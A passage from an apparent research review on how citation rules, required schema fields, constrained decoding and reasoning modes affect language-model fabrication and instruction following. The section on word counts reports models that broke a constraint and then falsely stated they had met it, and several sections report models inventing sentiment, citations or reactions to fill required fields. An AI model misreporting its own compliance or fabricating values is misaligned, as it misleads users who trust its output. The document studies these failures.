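The two experiments measure slightly different trade-offs, though. Niimi's models had a rule to break in every condition, so violations could fall as false records rose. In the later study, by Zhao and colleagues, the baseline prompt had no date window, and they don't report how many baseline citations would have fallen inside one. They found that adding a rule increased false content, but their study doesn't show how many violations the models avoided.

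### Why a date window is easy to obey and hard to satisfy

A model can satisfy the date window by writing a year the prompt allows, such as "2023", without knowing anything about the paper. To obey Niimi's journals-only rule, it has to tell journals from conferences. The date window was also more explicit. Either difference could explain why models that were not reasoning followed the date window but ignored the journals-only rule.

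Neither explains why the papers could not be found. The most likely reason is that the windows covered work that was scarce in the models' training data. All 144 windows ended in 2025, and their median length was five years. GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 date from 2024, so each window included papers published after the models were trained. Papers from the preceding few years had also had less time to accumulate the citations and discussion that would repeat their details in the training data.

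*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* adds some support. Its prompts asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. All ten had a higher rate of unverified citations when asked for recent work. The gap was 19 points overall, ranging from 12 for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. The prompts set no dates, so the effect doesn't depend on a strict date window. Some of the gap may arise, though, because the word "seminal" steers a model towards the papers it has seen most often, which are easier to recall.

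Zhao and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of the papers' recency from that of the narrow window. A five-year window ending in 2005 would be just as narrow but would cover papers the models know better. The requirement to cite exactly five papers may also have contributed, since a model that could recall only two suitable ones still had to supply five. The databases may also have poorer records of very recent work, in which case some of the "missing" papers exist. Such gaps could explain part of the fall from 23.5% to 1.9%, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

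The rates are a poor guide to current models, because three of the four models were about two years old by late 2026 and the paper identifies the fourth only as "Claude Sonnet". Training data from 2025 would include more of the papers in these windows, but a model trained on it would presumably have the same trouble with windows that ended in 2026.

### Lists with no required length

The book requests in KITAB help with the question of the exact count because they set no minimum number of titles. When Abdin and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an author's books from a given range of years, 46% of the titles it listed met the request, 33% were real books by the author from outside the range, and 21% were not by the author.

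A third of the titles broke the date rule in Abdin and colleagues' study, compared with at most 2.6% of citations in Zhao and colleagues' study, but the two studies checked different dates. The first used each book's true publication year. The second used the year stated in the citation, so a 2012 paper labelled 2022 would pass. Its low violation rate shows only that the models usually wrote years inside the window, whether or not those years were correct.

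KITAB also gives a reason to doubt that narrowing a request always makes a model invent more. When one prompt had GPT-4 first list all of an author's books, 42% of the titles were not by that author. When GPT-4 listed only the books that met one further condition, the figure was 26%. The narrower request didn't ask for a fixed number of titles, so the result fits the idea that a fixed count causes some of the false titles. This is only suggestive, because the prompts differed in other ways and asking for every book an author wrote also invites padding.

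Reasoning may have a different effect when a model can list fewer items. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compares Microsoft's Phi-4, a fairly small model, with two versions trained to reason, using KITAB requests with one condition on the books. Without reference material, precision (the share of listed books that were correct) rose from 19.3% to 23.2% in one reasoning version and 27.6% in the other. Recall (the share of correct books that the model listed) fell from 8.2% to 4.9% and 6.3%. Higher precision with lower recall suggests that the reasoning versions gave shorter lists, leaving out more correct and incorrect titles. Niimi's models could not do this because they had to produce ten records. Still, more than 70% of what the better reasoning version listed was wrong, and GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, beat both versions on both measures, so how much a model remembered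 mattered more on this task than whether it reasoned.

### Survey, non-disclosure and combined demands

Some demands do little harm. With the survey prompt, Claude Sonnet's verified share rose by 9.4 points from baseline (95% interval 2.8 to 16.2), while its fabricated share hardly moved. Because it also gave more citations, the number it got right doubled, from about 1.9 per answer to 3.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it had enough real references to draw on. The survey prompt also asked for more papers, arranged by approach, without excluding any. Asking for the main approaches to a topic may lead a model to cite the best-known work.

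Qwen, which lacked such a stock, did not benefit from the extra room. Its verified share fell from 9.0% to 2.0%, and 54.7% of its citations were fabricated, the highest rate in the study. Longer lists alone don't explain the drop in share, because the number of verified papers also fell, from about 0.45 per answer to 0.15. GPT-4o's small decline could be chance.

The non-disclosure prompt had the weakest effect. The changes for Claude Sonnet and Qwen were within the noise, and those for GPT-4o and LLaMA were only just outside it. Some of the decline may come from the measurement. Under this prompt the models more often left out the DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication. The program relied on DOIs to confirm that a paper exists, so it was more likely to miss real papers cited without one.

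Zhao and colleagues report that combining all three demands gave the worst results. The verified shares were lowest under that prompt, but the date window accounts for nearly all of the drop. For Claude Sonnet, 10.6% of citations were verified under the combined prompt and 11.9% under the date window alone, a difference well within the uncertainty. Its improvement on the survey prompt disappeared once the papers also had to be recent. All four models still gave between 7.4 and 8 citations per answer, even though almost none could be traced.

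### When the prompt leaves citations optional

Removing the demand for citations removes false citations but does not necessarily make the text more truthful. For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported claims about concepts.

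The study is too small to support strong conclusions about any one product, with only nine documents per system if the researchers divided them evenly. Some of these systems can also search the web in ordinary use, which makes them a less certain test of memory. But the results point in the same direction as the date-window result. The finding about free prompts is also a useful warning for researchers who count errors by checking references, because a document with no references gets a perfect score even if many of its claims are wrong.

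*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also tested prompts without even a request for sources. Its ten models answered 3,030 such questions on the same topics, and the parser found no formal citations in the answers. Asking for citations is therefore itself an output constraint, and models in that study responded to it with invented or garbled references between 11% and 57% of the time.

### Legal precedents and medical references

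Citing legal cases from memory requires unusually exact recall. American lawyers cite a case by volume, reporter and page, so "466 U.S. 668" is the case that begins on page 668 of volume 466 of the *United States Reports*. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search on about 24,000 items built from 1,000 US judicial opinions. In one task, the model read a legal question based on an opinion and had to name the authorities the court had cited. In another, it received some of those authorities and had to supply the rest.

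The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100 on the first task and 6.35 on the second. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, scored only about 4 on each. A real and relevant precedent counted as wrong if the court had not cited it, and even an experienced lawyer could not guess every case a judge would cite. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models invented more than 90% of their cases.

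Even when they scored badly, the models usually named a specific case or citation. Chen and colleagues took every answer that scored 40 or less on these two tasks and a third, which asked for the case behind an anonymised description, and counted how many named one. The figure was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5-mini. The prompts told the models to act as legal research experts and list the authorities directly, which wouldn't have encouraged them to withhold an answer.

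Chen and colleagues then told three smaller models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation. Llama 3.1-8B abstained in 37% of its answers and Qwen3-14B in 30%, but Mistral-7B in fewer than 2%. The instruction prevented some false citations, but correct answers stayed close to zero for all three models.

A medical study used a combination of rules closer to the one in the earlier experiments. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each list had to contain exactly ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later. The researchers switched off search and told the models not to fabricate anything. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing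 which model had written them, and agreed on 286.

In all, 55% of the references contained an error and 28% did not exist. The models differed greatly:

| | Any error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

Every request included the same rules, so the study can't show how many of these errors the date limit or the fixed count caused. DeepSeek still named mostly real papers under all of these rules. Errors also varied by topic. Grok-4 made none in its ten references on raised intracranial pressure that resists treatment, but all its references on multimodal monitoring were wrong.

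*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used clinical guidelines from American orthopaedic surgeons, found a lower rate of invented papers. Of 2,736 references, 195 (about 7%) were fabricated, though fewer than half were correct in every detail. The researchers used the default public version of ChatGPT, which may have had access to search, so the lower rate is weak evidence about what the model remembered.

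Seifi and Seyfi also checked whether each reference had an identifier, such as a DOI. The models gave none for 54% of the fabricated references, compared with 26% of the others. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 accounted for this pattern, while DeepSeek supplied an identifier for all eight of its fabricated references. A missing identifier was therefore a weak sign that the paper might not exist, and a prompt requiring identifiers could have removed that sign.

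## Required fields in structured output

Niimi's prompt instructed the models to fill every field but could not force them to. Developers who build software around a model often enforce this requirement automatically, because a program may fail if a field such as the volume number is missing. They use a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the required answer format, and apply it through constrained decoding.

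### From a schema to a masked token

The developer writes the schema, usually in JSON Schema notation. The schema names each field, gives its type (text, a whole number, a list) and marks which fields are required. It can also limit a field to a fixed list of values, known as an *enum*. The provider's software then compiles the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that determines which tokens may come next at any point in the answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs*, the company also adds an instruction to the prompt describing the expected format. The schema therefore affects the answer through both the prompt and the limit on tokens.

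At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder, the program that picks the next token, sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to 1, and picks from those. Written out in full, the rule that Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give for this is

q(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(x | s) / Σ p(y | s) · v(y | s).

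Here s is the text so far, x is a candidate for the next token, and p is the model's own probability. The factor v is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary, and q is the probability the decoder uses.

Suppose a field called "sentiment" allows only "positive", "negative" and "mixed", and the model has to fill it for a social-media post whose replies it can't see. Suppose also that each word is one token. Without the restriction, the model might give "unknown" a probability of 90%, "mixed" 6%, "positive" 3% and "negative" 1%. The decoder removes "unknown" and divides the other three by their total of 10%, which makes them 60%, 30% and 10%. The field will probably read "mixed", and the finished record won't show that the model had given "unknown" 90%. If the developer adds "unknown" to the list, the model picks it 90% of the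 time.

A known flaw of masking is that it checks only the next token, so it can steer a model into an ending the model would rarely have produced otherwise. Lee and colleagues describe methods that correct this by aiming to match the model's own probabilities for whole answers, restricted to those the grammar allows. These methods wouldn't help with the sentiment field, because the grammar doesn't allow "unknown" and its probability would still be zero.

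### Required, optional and nullable fields

The large providers all allow a required field to have an escape value, such as null. Under OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, developers must mark every field as required, but they can make one effectively optional by allowing null as a second type. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, which "can result in hallucinations" if the input is unrelated to the schema.

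Google makes fields optional by default. If a developer marks one as required and the prompt has too little information to fill it, the model answers mainly from its training data, according to Google Cloud's *Structured output*. A required field can therefore lead the model to recall an answer instead of taking it from the prompt. A field can instead be required but allowed to be null. In Google Cloud's example, a weather forecast gives no wind speed for Tuesday, so the model enters null in that field.

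Letting a model leave fields blank is harder in long forms. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request and 16 fields with more than one type, such as "text or null", because each one enlarges the grammar. It advises developers who hit these limits to make fields required where possible. Developers could still add "insufficient evidence" as an enum value, since that doesn't give the field a second type.

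### One unanswerable question in three formats

To measure what happens without an escape value, Usman wrote 40 social-media posts on subjects such as health claims and personal finance. Each came with engagement counts (one had 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but no reply text. The models had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the input.

In the first format, the model answered in two to four sentences of prose. In the second, it filled in a JSON schema where every field had an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null. The third required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation, with no escape values. A language model judged the prose, and a program scored the JSON answers, counting any concrete value in an unanswerable field as a fabrication. Usman also ran a control in which each post had three real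 replies that agreed with one another, so that a model that always declined would lose marks.

Nine of the 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other four were commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the share of trials in which models fabricated information, ordered from lowest to highest by their rate when they had escape values.

| | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema without |
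|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
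| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5, which ran at high reasoning effort, is the clearest case. It fabricated in 1 of 40 prose answers, in none of 40 JSON answers when the schema included escape values that let it answer honestly, and in all 40 when the schema lacked them. Since both schemas used JSON, the increase came from removing the honest option, not from the format itself. The 95% intervals are 0% to 9% with escape values and 91% to 100% without them, so chance can't explain the difference.

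Usman concludes more broadly that the format itself causes hallucination. Results from most of the other models can't show this, because those models already invented public reactions in prose. The nine open models did so in 91% of prose trials on average, which left little room for a schema to raise the rate. Among them, Gemma 4 e4B had the largest increase, from 65% in prose to 100% with a schema. Sonnet 4.6 fabricated slightly less often with a schema than in prose. The experiment therefore demonstrates a very strong format effect in one model and weaker effects in a few others.

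### Escape values that most open models left unused

Escape values worked for GPT-5.5 and nearly always for Opus. Eight of the nine open models ignored them and had fabrication rates between 92% and 100%, though Usman reports that all nine ignored them. The exception, Gemma 4 26B, used them in about 40% of trials and fabricated less often than it had in prose. Gemma 4 e4B, by contrast, declined to characterise the reaction in about a third of its prose answers but in only 8% of its answers to the schema with escape values, although it could decline in both.

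These schemas were only instructions in the prompt, so a model could also have ignored the format and replied in prose. Usman therefore reran the test with constrained decoding on five of the open models, in 40 trials each. When the enums had no escape value, the models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. When the grammar allowed an escape in every field, they fabricated in 100%. None of the five used an escape for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction, but two used "insufficient_evidence" for the level of controversy, 12 times in all.

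The 12 uses, nine by Qwen2.5 7B and three by Llama 3.1 8B, show that at least two of the models could produce the escape value. Usman makes the stronger claim that the models decline to use it whenever that would mean not giving an answer, but 12 entries are limited evidence for this. The five models had also invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, where nothing prevented them from declining. They may not have detected that the question was unanswerable, or they may have guessed sentiment from the number of likes and been less able to guess controversy.

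### An instruction that the schema overrode

Usman also tried instructing the models directly not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, with prose answers, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With the schema that had no escape values, it made no difference for four of six models: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models. A company that relied on such an instruction might therefore lose its protection without noticing when it switched from prose to JSON.

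No answer could obey both the instruction and the schema. Phi-4 obeyed the instruction by entering null everywhere, which the schema didn't allow, and so its fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0%. Constrained decoding would have prevented this. Opus mostly avoided fabricating with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, and even ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%.

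### Refusals that break the format

Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite of GPT-5.5. It invented a reaction in more than half of its prose answers, but when the schema had no escape values it refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it couldn't fill the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in 7. Sonnet fabricated in 90% of trials.

Since Haiku is the smallest of the three and Opus the largest, Usman concludes that resistance comes from training, not size. The results do rule out a steady improvement with size within this family. But the study didn't examine how Anthropic trained the models, so it can't show why they differ.

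A program that expects JSON fails when a model refuses in an honest paragraph, just as it fails on garbled text. Usman calls this drawback of refusing the "refusal tax". Without an escape value, GPT-5.5 fabricated information to fit the format, and Haiku broke the format with truthful answers. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both problems.

Haiku could refuse only because no decoder enforced the schema. Usman tested constrained decoding only on open models, none of which had refused without it. Anthropic lets a refusal take precedence over the schema, and OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field, but their guides describe this for safety refusals and don't mention refusals for lack of evidence. So we don't know whether Haiku would still avoid fabrication if constrained decoding kept it from refusing in prose.

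### Support tickets and fields that can hold a disclaimer

A second set of inputs was 20 customer-support tickets. Each listed details such as the call's length, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but instead of the customer's words it had only a note that the call had not been transcribed. The schema asked for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quotation. GPT-5.5 again fabricated answers in 0% of trials when responding in prose, 0% when the schema allowed escape values and 100% when it did not.

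Fabrication differed greatly between fields. GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment, such as "frustrated", in all 20 tickets and complaints in three. It never invented a quotation, and wrote "no quote available" in that field instead. A disclaimer fits in a text field but not in an enum without an escape value. The 100% therefore means only that every record contained at least one false field. The absence of invented quotations also contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard".

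Entering "frustrated" is less serious than making up a quotation, because a high-priority ticket from someone who has already called three times gives some reason to suspect frustration. A human clerk might enter the same guess. But anyone who later reads the database will take the guess for a record of how the customer sounded.

The three Claude models fabricated nothing about the customers in any format. When the schema had no escape values, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned a JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. This broke the required schema, but a program could still read the reason. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled every field correctly, so the refusals didn't come from general caution.

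Sonnet fabricated in 90% of the social-media trials and in none of the ticket trials, so its honesty seems to vary with the task. Usman suggests that safety training may treat attributing invented words to one person as a harm but summarising a crowd as harmless inference. The ticket schema also asked for a customer's exact words, which makes the missing evidence harder to overlook. Either way, a low fabrication rate on one kind of form is poor evidence of a low rate on another.

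### Missing input and missing memory

All the inputs were synthetic and came from templates, so 40 trials are less informative than 40 unrelated cases. The commercial models ran inside their makers' command-line programs, which may add instructions that Usman couldn't see. Usman argues that hidden instructions would weaken the measured effect, but that is a guess, since a program built for coding might just as well include instructions to follow formats strictly.

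The experiment also didn't compare reasoning on with reasoning off. GPT-5.5 fabricated information in a required field even at high reasoning effort, but the results don't show whether high effort makes fabrication more or less likely than low effort.

In Usman's task, the replies to the made-up post didn't exist, so a model could fill the field only by inventing something. In Niimi's task, *Autoformer* has a real publication record, which a model may remember fully, partly or not at all. Usman's results make it more plausible that Niimi's all-fields rule alone caused models to invent some volume and page numbers, but they don't explain why a model would attribute a real paper to a different journal.

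### Lost accuracy on questions that have answers

Lee and colleagues studied whether a required format makes models worse at questions that do have answers. They define the *format tax* as a model's score when it answers freely minus its score when it must use a format. They tested six open models and four commercial ones on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

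One study gave models the same prompts with and without constrained decoding, to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of masking tokens. On the mathematics, science and logic questions, the request alone lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce it. Across all the prompts tested, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but didn't improve accuracy.

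The likely reason is that models show less of their working when they have to follow a format. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most, whether the answer got shorter or longer.

Lee and colleagues found two ways to recover the loss. The first is to have the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass. This raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, with a significant improvement in 42 of 72 comparisons and a significant decline in two. The second is to use a reasoning mode, which raised accuracy by 9.2 points, with 43 improvements and 11 declines. Some of the second gain is the usual benefit of reasoning. SmolLM3, a small open model, went from 67.4% to 89.0% on mathematics with reasoning and no required format. But when both formatted and free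 answers followed reasoning, little of the loss remained. Each model's average on each task was between 3 points lower and 8 points higher with formatting than without it. Reasoning didn't close the gap on the writing test.

Three of the four commercial models showed little or no loss when the prompt asked for a structured format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when masking enforced a format other than JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML, compared with 3 when the prompt only asked for XML. Under enforcement, it began filling the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which satisfy the grammar but don't answer the question.

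Harder problems and longer schemas can bring the loss back in commercial models. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used difficult competition problems and a JSON schema with separate fields for the known values, the approach, and each step with its verification. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had shown no loss in the earlier study, fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it reached its token limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points, and quadrupling its token limit did not reduce the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no measurable loss. Haiku lost only 8 points when the prompt asked for the same analysis in prose, so most of its loss came from the format rather than the extra instructions. Letting the models reason freely and format their answers afterwards recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

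### Valid records with wrong values

The problems that a guaranteed format can hide are easier to see in very small models, such as those that can run on a phone. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The models either were asked for JSON in the prompt or had to answer under constrained decoding, with a schema that contained only the answer.

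| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Accuracy nearly halved, but few usable correct answers were lost, because many of the correct answers in the first column were in JSON that software couldn't use. The bigger change was that almost every failure under enforcement was a well-formed record with a wrong answer, which a program would accept. Without enforcement, over a third of the records were malformed, and a program would have rejected them. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the enforced schema because it was so poor at writing JSON unaided.

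In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Its output was valid every time, whether or not the decoder enforced the schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. One request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes. The right number was in the request, so the model didn't need to recall or invent anything.

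Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. If the schema had impaired the model's processing of the request in general, we would expect wrong names and dates too. The fault seems more specific to how the model and the decoder handled the duration. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy on the main test varied with the decoding software, so the 43-point drop shouldn't be taken as typical.

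The larger role of masking in these results seems to conflict with *The Format Tax*, where the request caused most of the accuracy loss. *The Format Tax* tested larger models, and its schemas had a field for reasoning before the answer, whereas Ray's main schema had no space for reasoning. In a smaller study, Ray let four models solve the problem before putting the answer into the schema. Accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema, and every record was valid.

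### Why recovered accuracy does not imply honesty

Reasoning before filling in the schema recovers accuracy on mathematics problems because it helps the model find the correct answer, which the schema has a field to hold. It doesn't solve the problem when a required sentiment field allows only "positive", "negative" and "mixed", and there is no evidence of sentiment. The model can work out that the evidence is missing, but the field has no value for reporting this, so every permitted entry is a fabrication.

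GPT-5.5 already had one of the two remedies, reasoning at high effort before it filled in the form. Its prose answers show that it could identify the missing evidence, yet it fabricated in all 40 trials. Reformatting in a second pass would face the same obstacle, because even if the first pass correctly stated that no replies were visible, the second would have to turn that statement into one of the three allowed words. Nobody has reported testing the two-pass approach on Usman's inputs, and a model might refuse at the second step, as Haiku did. Where the schema has an escape value, reasoning could help a model use it when appropriate, but that is also untested.

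Two Claude models appear in both lines of research, and the model that did better in one did worse in the other. Sonnet 4.6 lost no measurable accuracy to JSON on Fan's hard mathematics problems but fabricated in 90% of Usman's social-media trials. Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points on the same problems but never fabricated when the schema had no escape values. The schemas and tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model's accuracy in a format is a poor guide to whether it will fabricate a value for an unanswerable field.

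Benchmarks for structured output are beginning to measure more than valid syntax. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) checks whether each value agrees with the source document. *ExtractBench* (2026) separates two errors that a single accuracy score would combine. These are *omission*, where the model leaves out a value that the document contains, and *hallucination*, where it supplies a value although the correct entry is null. GPT-5.5's "frustrated" entries for untranscribed calls would count as hallucinations under that scheme if the answer key listed null for them.

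## When reasoning improves compliance with constraints and when it does not

GPT-5.2 broke the journals-only rule in 75% of its records without reasoning and in 13% at medium reasoning effort. Reasoning may help because the model can use its notes to restate the rule, list candidate papers, test each one and replace those that fail. When asked for papers on time-series transformers, it might reject Informer because AAAI is a conference and keep the article on Temporal Fusion Transformers because the *International Journal of Forecasting* is a journal. Without notes, the model has to choose papers as it writes its answer, and it can't take back a title it has already written.

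Reasoning can also make a model less likely to follow a constraint. Long reasoning separates the instruction from the answer, which may weaken the instruction's influence. The model may also focus on what to say and neglect a small rule about form, or its reasoning may lead it to add an explanation that the user ruled out.

### Gains on counting, losses on exact form

The cleanest comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model. Senthil Kumar (2026) did this in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* with five open Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. He tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as "no commas". The program scored only the final answer, not the reasoning.

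With thinking, the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint fell by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. The net change was small because 10% to 20% of prompts switched between passing and failing, and the switches in each direction largely cancelled out. In the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, 4.8% of prompts went from failing to passing and 5.4% went from passing to failing.

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of constraint into three groups by how thinking affected compliance, then applied the same groups to four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan. The table shows the change in pass rate with thinking, in percentage points. The two columns use slightly different averages, so it is safer to compare the signs of the changes than their sizes.

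| Group | Examples | Qwen3 | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Minimum word count, limit on how often a letter appears | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all lower case, exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Forbidden words, required keywords, valid JSON | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The Qwen3 column can't confirm the grouping, because Senthil Kumar defined the precision group as the types that thinking consistently made worse in those models. The Hunyuan column is a fairer test, and all four Hunyuan models show the same split. Their overall results differ from Qwen3's, though, because thinking raised the share of prompts passed in three of them and made no difference in the fourth.

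Much of the loss on precision constraints seems to come from longer answers, which give a model more chances to use a forbidden comma or capital letter. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it doesn't measure exactly how much of the loss is due to length.

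*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests even finer control, with tasks that operate on individual characters. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, scored 89.9% without thinking and did worse with thinking when the prompt included one worked example. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four tasks that it nearly always got right with or without it.

Some of the flips on IFEval may be noise. Senthil Kumar tried to reverse them by copying a model's internal activity, recorded as it read the prompt in the mode that passed, into the mode that failed. At least one such copy reversed 52% of the flips on precision constraints and 31% of those on planning constraints. Senthil Kumar treats these reversals as a clue to where the two kinds of failure arise. But the two modes' prompts differ only by an empty reasoning block at the end of the thinking-off version, and Qwen3 processes text from left to right.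 Its activity over the shared part should therefore already be the same in both modes, and copying it should change nothing. The reversals may have happened only because borderline answers change easily when a model runs again.

### Correct plans and false word counts

Even where thinking helps on average, a model can write a sensible plan and then fail to carry it out. One prompt asked for two poems totaling at least 300 words. The smallest Qwen3 model planned 150 words for each, wrote 247 altogether, and added "(Word count: 300)" at the end.

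Another prompt asked for an employee evaluation form in which the letter "i" appeared fewer than six times. The 4-billion-parameter model went through its planned headings letter by letter and settled on a total of five. It then wrote a full page of ordinary prose under those headings and ended by stating that the count was five, when it was actually 69.

Both models broke the constraint and falsely stated that they had met it. A user who trusted the statement would be worse off than one who received the same text without it. Senthil Kumar chose these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such statements are.

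A rough measure of the notes' relevance to the constraint also did little to predict success. For planning constraints, its correlation with passing was about 0.02. The measure came from a program built to rank search results, which can detect that the notes discuss a word count but not whether they count correctly.

If models often fail to carry out their plans, asking them to plan should help less than asking them to check the finished text. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tests both on Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with up to 12 constraints in one request. Telling the models to plan first had no consistent effect. Asking them to check and revise their drafts raised the share of answers that met every constraint by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude. The constraints concerned form, such as the number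 of sentences or the use of a given word, so the models could check them from the draft alone.

### Attention to the constraint

A prompt can also make a model reason by telling it to think step by step. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Thinking Fails* on IFEval and on ComplexBench, which combines constraints that depend on one another. In their preprint, the prompt lowered scores for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench. Li and colleagues report that the conference version extends the finding to more than 20 models.

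The loss varied widely. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%, the same score as its built-in reasoning mode. The largest losses are therefore better evidence about small models following an unfamiliar prompt than about commercial reasoning modes.

Li and colleagues also read more than 1,500 cases. Reasoning sometimes helped with structure and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. When it hurt compliance, the model had often focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer that was supposed to contain no English.

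To look for a cause, they measured how much weight the models gave to the words of the constraint. Each time a transformer writes a token, each of its layers assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. *Constraint attention* is the average weight on the tokens that state the constraints:

α(*l*, *t*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ *a*ⱼ(*l*, *t*), summed over every token *j* in *C*.

Here *C* is the set of constraint tokens in the prompt, |*C*| is their number, and *a*ⱼ(*l*, *t*) is the weight that layer *l* gives to token *j* when the model writes its *t*-th token. Li and colleagues averaged α over the answer, excluding the reasoning, and compared runs with and without reasoning. Constraint attention was usually lower with reasoning. In the small Qwen model they examined most closely, it fell further on the prompts where reasoning did harm.

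Some of that fall occurs simply because the context gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, each token would get 1%. After 900 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.1%, even though the model still gave the constraint as much weight as any other text. The measure α also counts only attention to the original words in the prompt, so it misses attention to any reminder the model writes in its reasoning, such as "remember, no commas".

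Dilution doesn't easily explain why attention fell further on the prompts where reasoning reduced compliance. That explanation would require longer reasoning on those prompts, and Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance. But they didn't test whether raising or lowering attention changes compliance, so low attention could be a result of failure rather than its cause.

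### Mathematics and obedience

Distance seems to matter more when the reasoning is long and the problem is hard. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, attached one to three constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. The constraints included answering in Chinese and staying under 500 words. Of the 23 open reasoning models tested, the best met every constraint on only 50.7% of problems.

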